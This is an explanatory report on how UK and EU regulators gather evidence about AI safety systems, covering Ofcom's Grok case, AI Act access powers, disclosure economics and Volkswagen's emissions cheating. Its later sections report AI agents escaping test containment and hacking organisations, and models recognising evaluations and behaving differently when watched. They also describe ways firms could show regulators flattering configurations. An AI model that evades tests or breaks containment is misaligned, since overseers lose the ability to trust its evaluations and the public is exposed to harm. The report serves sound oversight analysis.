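Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK, as Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. X replied on time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January after reviewing the evidence it had.

Three days later, Ofcom noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

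In the week after it opened the investigation, Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests, and by February it was sending more (Ofcom, 2026). In October, Ofcom said it had examined, among other things, how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X made moderation decisions about those reports. Ofcom has published neither its questions nor X's answers, so it is unclear whether X supplied filter scores and logs or mainly policies and descriptions.

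The investigation found a fault in X's live age gate. Under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still open pornography behind it. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom doesn't explain whether it was found in X's documents or through Ofcom's own accounts.

By 14 October 2026, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated that day, Ofcom has set aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making findings, to concentrate on the duties covering illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in the illegal content duties, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's response before deciding.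 Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

None of these statements mentions a remote viewing, a skilled person's report or an audit. Ofcom doesn't publish every notice it sends, so it may have watched Grok's filters run without announcing it.

Ofcom has been more open about enforcing ordinary information notices. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two of them, including a request for the site's risk assessment. It added £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000. The Act requires platforms to write such an assessment, but they only have to send it to Ofcom if the regulator formally requests it.

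Under a separate arrangement with Ofcom, X promised in May 2026 to review users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. X's first quarterly figures met both targets, and Ofcom plans to check those figures against its own tests. But the targets measure how fast moderators review reports, not whether they decide correctly, and Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X removes illegal posts.

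### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act was not written with chatbots in mind and covers only some of them. Ofcom explained in its February update that a chatbot is entirely outside the Act if it doesn't let users interact with one another, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Much of what a covered chatbot produces may also fall outside the Act.

Grok's images on X are covered because users share them with each other, which makes them user-generated content. In the separate Grok app, a person can ask for an image that only they see. Ofcom concluded that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there, although a service that generates pornography must still check its users' ages.

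The Act probably applies to some of ChatGPT's replies and not others, even within a single conversation. If ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question about suicide methods, the search results it passes on are likely to be covered, but the Act's duties on illegal content and children's safety don't apply to a reply it draws from its training alone. A filter that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in private chats would therefore be largely outside Ofcom's remit.

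City AM reported on 16 February 2026 that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, planned to bring AI chatbots under the Act. In its October update, Ofcom mentions no amendment doing so. It attributes the new restrictions on the standalone Grok to "engagement" with SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. One restriction blocks users from making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes, and another stops people with UK internet addresses from using Grok's image generator for pornography. Ofcom obtained the first restriction in January, when it had no power to investigate the illegal images themselves.

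The gap also affects what Ofcom can watch. It can send written questions to anyone who appears to have relevant information, but it can require a remote viewing only from a regulated service or from certain businesses that support such a service or control access to it. SpaceXAI might qualify through its work for X, because the Act's definition of "ancillary service" includes services that help provide part of a regulated platform. Ofcom hasn't said publicly whether it does. If SpaceXAI doesn't qualify, and X's staff can't show how Grok's filters work, Ofcom may have to rely on SpaceXAI's written answers.

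## The European Commission's power to demand access to models

Ofcom can watch a firm's employees run a system but can't run it itself, whereas the European Commission can. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order a firm to give it access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The order can cover the model's weights and source code. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. By 4 December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic written questions about their escaped agents, but it had not ordered either firm to give it access.

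### From written questions to fines

If the Commission wanted to know whether a chatbot's filter stops people from getting help with a biological weapon, it would normally start with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the firm has to supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The firm compiles the reply, and might report that its filter caught 98 per cent of dangerous prompts in an internal test without explaining who wrote those prompts.

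If the reply is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, itself or through independent experts. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission's list of these risks, quoted in WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, includes biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Help with a biological weapon clearly belongs on the list, but it would be harder to argue that a filter's failure to notice a suicidal teenager does.

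In the example, the Commission sends 500 dangerous requests of its own and the filter blocks 400, so the filter's recall on that test is 80 per cent rather than 98. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the firm reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can hold talks with the firm first, and can make binding any commitments the firm offers.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a firm for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Because the maximum is the same for all of these, a firm that expected an evaluation to go very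 badly might prefer to refuse access and pay the fine. The Commission could respond by trying to restrict the model's sale in the EU.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in more detail. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask questions or demand access without first opening formal proceedings. It can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a firm appears to have broken the Act.

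### What a firm must open

The AI Act mentions only access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send prompts to a model, and through other appropriate means, "including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation gives a much longer list.

| Access the Commission may request | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send thousands of prompts automatically and record the answers |
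| Source code | Read how the firm's software runs the model and handles its answers |
| Weights | Run the model separately, or train it further to see what it can do without its refusals |
| Hosting infrastructure | See which machines and programs a prompt passes through |
| System state | Inspect and change what is happening inside the system while the model answers |
| "All levels of access granted to employees" | Use the tools that the firm's own engineers use |

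This access is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The final item resembles the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised OpenAI's outside assessors, who then had to negotiate for it. But the regulation covers access to a model, so it probably wouldn't let an official read the staff's Slack messages.

Any access the Commission demands must be appropriate to the objectives of its evaluation, and the decision ordering it must name the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. Officials therefore need to know quite a lot about a firm's systems before they write the decision, as Ofcom's staff do before a remote viewing.

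The decision can also set minimum speeds. If a firm let the Commission send only one prompt a minute, 10,000 prompts would take almost a week, compared with about 17 minutes at ten a second.

Article 2 also requires firms to ensure that no technical or other constraint will "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A firm might have to lift a daily limit on prompts, for example, or stop its systems from banning the Commission's account for asking about nerve agents. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI voluntarily, but the Commission could require a firm to do so. Firms and the Commission could still disagree about what "materially" means. A firm could argue that letting experts examine the weights only in a locked room on its premises is a sensible precaution against theft, and the Commission might reply that its experts can't run their software there.

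### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a firm to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a firm could read the dangerous requests used to test its filter, it could adjust the filter to block those requests and little else. The draft regulation went slightly further and allowed the Commission to have such logging removed as well as disabled, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

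This secrecy makes it harder to test offline monitoring and human review, because neither can work if the firm keeps no record of the Commission's prompts. The Commission could test the real-time filters with logging off, then use ordinary accounts under invented names to see whether a reviewer notices a threat.

Logs also protect the firm, because an access log might be the only sign that someone had stolen an official's password and used it to copy a model's weights. Since the Commission can disable logging only where necessary, a firm could reasonably propose keeping an encrypted log that only the Commission can open.

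A provision in Article 14 may also be useful for live systems. When firms share information in real time, the Commission decides how they share it and for how long. The article doesn't specify what information, but a running count of flags and unread cases would be an obvious choice.

### Whether a "model" includes its filters

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a "general-purpose AI model". A filter is usually a separate program, and a queue of cases waiting for human review isn't part of any model. A firm could therefore argue that the Commission may examine its model but not most of its live safety system.

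The wording gives this argument some support. According to a recital to the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A filter fits the description of such a component well. The implementing regulation also requires access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the infrastructure it lists is what hosts the model.

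The draft's history also helps the firm a little. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked the Commission to state that its powers cover model versions with and without guardrails. Uuk argued that testing only the released version might hide dangerous abilities. The final text doesn't mention guardrails. The Commission may have rejected the idea or thought it unnecessary.

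The purpose of an evaluation supports a broader reading. The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Firms reduce those risks partly with filters. An examiner who couldn't see the filters often couldn't tell whether the firm had complied, so access to them would be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Employee-level access also supports the broader reading, because at least some employees can see and change a filter's threshold.

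The broader reading is probably right about the filters. At a minimum, the ban on obstructive constraints should let the Commission compare a model's answers with the filters on and off. The argument is weaker for reviewers' decisions and police referrals, which are records of what people did. The Commission could still request those records under Article 91 if they are relevant to a systemic risk, but the firm would select and compile them.

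### A second route, through the chatbot

The Commission can also reach the filters through its AI Office. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 made the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These systems include ChatGPT and the Claude chatbot. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used by financial institutions, law enforcement and courts.

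Under the new Article 75a, printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can order a firm to give it access to these systems and explain them. It can also make the firm keep relevant data and documents, which would help preserve conversations and scores that the firm would otherwise delete. Officials can inspect remotely or on site, though some national laws require a court's permission for a visit. A firm that refuses to submit to an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a firm with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

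This wording suits a live safety system better, because a filter is much easier to describe as part of a chatbot than as part of a model. But Article 75a is for enforcing the Act's rules on systems, and the rules on systemic risk apply to the model. The rules on systems require fairly little of a general chatbot. For example, it must not manipulate people in certain harmful ways, and it must tell them that they are talking to a machine.

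If the Commission used Article 75a to examine a biological-weapons filter, the firm could object that the Commission was using the rules on chatbots to investigate a model. The Commission could answer that Article 75a allows it to use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act, which contains the rules on both chatbots and models. No court appears to have considered the question.

### Independent experts

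The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Before it does, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider the experts' contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential material and stay independent throughout the appointment. A firm can raise concerns about an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or their security is inadequate.

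The Commission normally finds experts through an open call and may keep a list of them. It can also appoint them directly from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models and can warn of systemic risks.

These rules would affect the assessors with the most relevant experience. Apollo Research began a four-month assignment at OpenAI in November 2026. If it ends on time, the Commission would have to consider that contract until at least March 2028. The $400,000 of free computing credits that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues might count as a shared resource. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so neither would automatically disqualify anyone. That seems sensible while few people know how to evaluate these models, though a firm that disliked an assessor's finding would probably bring up the contract.

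Uuk found the draft's independence rules too weak. He compared them with those of the European Medicines Agency, whose experts can't have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and made seven recommendations.

| What Uuk asked for | The final regulation |
|---|---|
| No current ties to any provider, including research funding, computing access and advisory roles | Partly met: experts must stay independent, but the text doesn't name all these ties |
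| Public declarations of interest | Partly met: experts must make declarations, but the text doesn't require publication |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | Mostly met: the Commission may remove them but doesn't have to |
| A 12-month wait before an expert joins a provider | Not met |
| Interim measures after proceedings open, and expressly for models already on sale | Not met |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No specific protection |
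| Rules for imposing repeated penalties until a provider complies | Not met |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a formal way for civil society to submit evidence | Not met |
| Evaluation periods suited to the model's complexity and risk | Not met: the Commission decides each time |
| Access to versions with and without guardrails | Not stated |

The Commission can use an interim measure to stop a firm "making available" a model. The AI Act defines this as any commercial supply in the EU, not just the first, so the measure should also cover a model already on sale. But the regulation provides for interim measures only before proceedings open, so the Commission would apparently have to use one against OpenAI or Anthropic before starting the formal case.

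The Commission has no duty to publish its evaluations. Its officials could discover that a popular chatbot's filter had 80 per cent recall, persuade the firm to improve it and never tell the public. Publishing a redacted summary like the one Uuk proposed could inform the public without giving much help to anyone trying to evade the filter.

The redrafting also helped firms. The March draft gave them at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, and the final text gives them at least 21.

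### Mythos and access by invitation

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on firms to offer it access to their models. That spring, OpenAI offered it access to a model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and had not given the Commission access.

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that by June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that supports the Commission's digital policy department. It isn't publicly known whether ENISA used the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, said access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office had its full powers.

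ENISA's use of Mythos would in any case have differed from an evaluation of Anthropic. An agency looking for flaws in European software mainly needs a model that finds them. Such access wouldn't necessarily include the thresholds and review records needed to check Anthropic's safeguards.

### The first requests

Officials said that OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before announcing it publicly, and that Anthropic did the same with its models' break-ins at three organisations (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

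This voluntary reporting had gaps. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and the other concerned safety and security. The Commission didn't publicly name the recipients of the safety requests, but Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that they included providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the requests covered three topics, beginning with security and whether firms run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to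 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both firms over the hacking. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews story, reported that the AI Office had found that the documents the two firms supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

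The scientific panel helped write the AI Office's questions to the two firms after its October meeting. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the firms had changed their risk assessments and safety practices as a result.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission sent each firm two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The replies arrived more than four months after the Hugging Face attack and almost three months after the first formal requests.

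The AI Office asked for every breach, which made it harder for the firms to discuss only the incidents they had already published. The answers still depend on what each firm noticed and what it counts as a breach. California had alleged eight days earlier that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, so the Commission can compare that figure with OpenAI's reply. If the reply lists fewer breaches, the Commission could ask about the difference.

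On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both firms that month, though the decision could slip to January 2027. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, and the Commission had not confirmed the plan.

### The dispute over testing before release

The planned cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers what a firm does with a model before selling it. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

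Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a firm puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support his view. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face in either sense.

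The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline, so the attack looks more like a failed laboratory test than a real-world test.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, took a middle position. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official thought it had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The official's position would explain why the AI Office asked whether the breaches had affected the EU.

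The comparison makes sense as policy, because a person whose data an agent steals is harmed whether or not the agent was on the market. It is harder to defend as a reading of the Act, because Article 2(8) excludes an activity according to when it takes place and contains no exception for tests that go wrong.

The Commission gave Soares a broader argument, that firms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 refers to risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. By this argument, the Commission could pursue OpenAI for inadequate precautions whether or not an agent reached the EU.

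A firm could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If OpenAI never sold the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it may never have had a duty under Article 55 to assess that model's risks.

The Commission may have a stronger case with models that were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if OpenAI was supplying it in the EU by then, the exclusion for testing "prior to" release wouldn't obviously apply. The same would be true of any Claude model that Anthropic had already released when the model broke into the three organisations. The Commission could then use the incidents as evidence when asking whether the firms had properly assessed the risks of the models they were selling.

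Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the AI Act as product legislation, which fits badly with a product that causes harm before it goes on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested checking whether firms keep the promises in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories commit to reassessing risks after serious incidents and to adding safeguards when risks become unacceptable.

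### Why the Commission hasn't ordered access

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg on 4 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two firms' replies. So it had not ordered access to either firm's models under Article 92, and there is no public sign of an order against any other provider.

It is not very surprising that the Commission had not started an evaluation. To justify one by citing insufficient answers, it first has to read the answers, which it had had for only ten days. It could have gone straight to an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk, but it would have needed people to carry it out. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in June, and the office was adding another 38 people at the end of July. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told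 Soares that the office needed more political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

Bloomberg noted that the investigations could worsen relations with the United States, where Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An order to hand over a model's weights would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a letter asking questions.

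Uuk has argued that requests for information alone are not enough to enforce the Act. In this case, though, access to a model would answer only some of the Commission's questions. It could show whether a model now on sale still tries to escape from a test environment. The Commission would need messages and interviews to learn why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June.

Ordering access to the experimental model behind the attack would raise further problems, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and could argue that the Act never covered it. Pandit warned that providers can tell a regulator they have shut one model down and now use another. The Commission could examine the replacement, but a good result would not establish whether OpenAI had taken proper precautions in July.

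## How evidence chosen by the firm can mislead a regulator

The Commission has written replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and must decide how to interpret anything they leave out. Economists studied a similar problem with sellers in the early 1980s and found that buyers who are suspicious enough can get the whole truth from a seller who is free to stay silent. But this result depends on several assumptions, most of which don't hold for AI firms.

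### When silence is informative

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them later, so the seller can't lie. If the label promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

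Suppose every firm knows its filter's recall, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If no firm published its figure, a regulator would assume the average, 0.5, and every firm above 0.5 would want to publish. The average of the remaining firms would then be 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until only the very worst firm had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Smith works through an example with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

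In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed "persuasion games", in which an interested party selects the data a decision-maker sees. One example is a regulated firm and its regulator. The regulator's best response is extreme scepticism, treating any missing data as bad news.

### When a firm may have no evidence

In practice people often withhold information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers do so. In the model Smith presents, the audience can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

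Suppose again that recall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but that with probability u a firm has no evidence of its recall and can't prove that it has none. Firms publish results above some threshold t and hide those below it.

The silent firms then include a share u of all firms, which have no evidence and an average recall of 1/2. They also include a share (1 − u)t, which are hiding results that average t/2. The regulator can't tell these firms apart, so it assigns each of them the average of the whole silent group:

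[u/2 + (1 − u)t²/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u)t]

A firm whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or hiding it, since otherwise the threshold would move. So t must equal this average. Multiplying out gives (1 − u)t² + 2ut − u = 0, whose positive solution is t = √u/(1 + √u).

If u is 0.25, then t is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Suppose there are 1,200 firms. Of these, 300 have no evidence and average 0.5. Another 300 have results below 1/3, averaging 1/6, and hide them. The remaining 600 publish. The 600 silent firms average 1/3, which matches the threshold.

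| Chance that a firm has no evidence | Firms hide results below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |

If firms have even a 1 per cent chance of having no evidence, a tenth of them can stay silent, although a regulator can be fairly sure that a silent firm is hiding something. At 25 per cent, silence is much weaker evidence of hiding. The regulator is then also unfair to firms that have no evidence, because it treats them as having a recall of 1/3 when their true average is 1/2.

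### Why the assumptions fail for AI firms

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has evidence, but an AI firm can choose whether to measure its filter's recall. A bad result may come out later in a lawsuit, so a firm that expects one has a reason not to test. A regulator can reduce u, the probability that the firm has no evidence, by requiring the measurement. The firm can then no longer plausibly say that it doesn't know the filter's recall.

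Verifying what firms say is a bigger problem. Grossman's result assumes that buyers can check a statement at negligible cost, as they can with the weight of a diamond. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that fraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. The UK's offence of giving Ofcom false information serves that purpose, but someone still has to discover the falsehood. When OpenAI told Canada's privacy commissioners that GPT-4 was 100 per cent effective at blocking private information, the commissioners had no similarly easy way to check the claim.

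Scepticism also works only if the audience can act on it. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty can refuse to pay, but a regulator usually has to prove a breach before it can impose a penalty. Canada's federal privacy office relied on OpenAI's account of its masking tool even though the company had refused access to its systems, so the refusal did OpenAI little harm on that point. Courts in California are better able to deal with silence, since a judge can treat disputed facts as proved if a party keeps refusing to produce evidence.

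Disclosure can also harm a firm, because it may reveal trade secrets or help attackers. If publishing does harm c, according to Smith, a firm is indifferent between publishing and hiding a result when that result minus c equals the average of all results below it. With recall spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is half the result, so firms hide everything below 2c. If publishing harms a firm as much as a drop of 0.1 in its perceived recall, it hides any result below 0.2. A confidential reading room would reduce the harm, so firms would disclose more bad results.

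An AI firm may also have far more evidence than a regulator can read. Milgrom showed that if an audience can absorb only a few results, the firm will report its best ones. Suppose a firm has tested its filter on 20 sets of messages, and the results are spread evenly between 70 and 90 per cent recall. The average is 80 per cent, but the best three average about 89. A regulator who knows there were 20 tests can infer that the other 17 went no better than the worst of the three, but one who doesn't know might think the firm ran only three. Milgrom noted that full disclosure requires an audience that can check the claim "I have reported everything I know".

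These models may underestimate firms' willingness to publish bad news. Smith points out that managers disclose it often, and more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying silent. OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents fit that pattern, but a regulator can't tell from them how many similar cases the company left out.

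### Four ways to mislead without lying

A firm can mislead a regulator with evidence that is accurate in every detail. It may not intend to, since engineers make most of the choices that shape the evidence for ordinary reasons.

A firm can make a safety filter look more effective than it is by choosing which messages to test it on. Suppose a self-harm filter catches 95 per cent of messages that mention suicide openly but only 40 per cent of those that hint at it. If 30 per cent of at-risk users write openly and the rest hint, the filter's recall (the share of at-risk messages it catches) is 56.5 per cent in live use. On a test set in which 90 per cent of the messages are open, its recall is 89.5 per cent. The recall reported for OpenAI's masking tool may also overstate its performance in live use, because it came from a synthetic benchmark.

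If a firm's agents escape from tests 80 times in a year and cause damage in three cases, the firm can truthfully report 80 incidents or three, depending on whether its definition requires damage. Different definitions may partly explain the gap between the 19 cases OpenAI has published and the 80 or more losses of control California alleges. SB 53 has the same problem, because its own definition mostly requires actual harm.

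A firm can mislead a regulator by showing it a configuration that differs from the live one. For example, a test copy with stricter filters would make the system look better than the product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI's July test of Mythos 5 openly left out the cyber safeguards used on general-release models. That difference could only have made the system look worse than the product.

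**A firm can report a true figure but withhold its context.** For example, it might report that its reviewers take ten minutes on average to deal with a flag, without mentioning that they never open 40% of flags. In a real case, Anthropic showed METR less favourable examples that it left out of its public risk report.

Even a figure that doesn't flatter the firm can lack context. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The blogger cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audits make the model look safer than it is if it became more careful when it suspected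 a test, but more dangerous than it is if it became more reckless because it thought nobody real could be hurt.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that performed differently in tests than in normal use. In the United States, carmakers run most of the official emissions tests themselves and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the laboratory, Volkswagen's cars met the limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

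In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work and published it in 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both passed when the team had them tested on rollers in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the gap between the Volkswagens' road and laboratory results.

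Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's air regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve the following year's diesels. According to the EPA, the software detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced their effectiveness at other times. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion fine.

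Volkswagen's laboratory measurements could be accurate and still be useless as evidence of what the cars emitted on the road. Repeating the tests would have produced more good results. The outsiders succeeded because they could buy or borrow a car and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's help.

An AI firm could build something similar into its filters by setting a lower blocking threshold for accounts it knows belong to a regulator. No AI firm is known to have done this, but Ofcom's plan to use accounts that platforms can't trace to the regulator would help guard against it.

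### AI models that suspect a test

AI models can also behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests which suggest that developers and regulators are losing some of their ability to see what models are doing. In 96 per cent of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently, because it may have considered the possibility and carried on as it would have anyway.

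In an OpenAI study published in November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

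The models did worse under test, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better. This may be because the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers cautioned that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models is a small sample.

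OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A regulator could therefore use such a test to compare two models, but shouldn't treat the score as the rate at which either misbehaves.

The uncertainty lets a firm dismiss a bad result on the ground that the model knew it was in a test, while accepting good results from tests that the model may have recognised just as easily. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, instead recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They re-created UK AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would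 harm real people.

The main difference from the Volkswagen case is that Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception by writing software to recognise the test, whereas AI models seem to have become better at spotting tests as they became more capable in general. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude in fact ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it.

This makes an AI firm less blameworthy but doesn't make its test results more reliable. Investigators could look for the code and emails behind Volkswagen's software, but there may be no equivalent evidence for an AI model, and the firm may be as mistaken about the model as the regulator is. A firm that honestly reports a misleading test score has probably not committed an offence such as giving false information, although this defence weakens once the firm's own research shows that scores and real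 behaviour differ.

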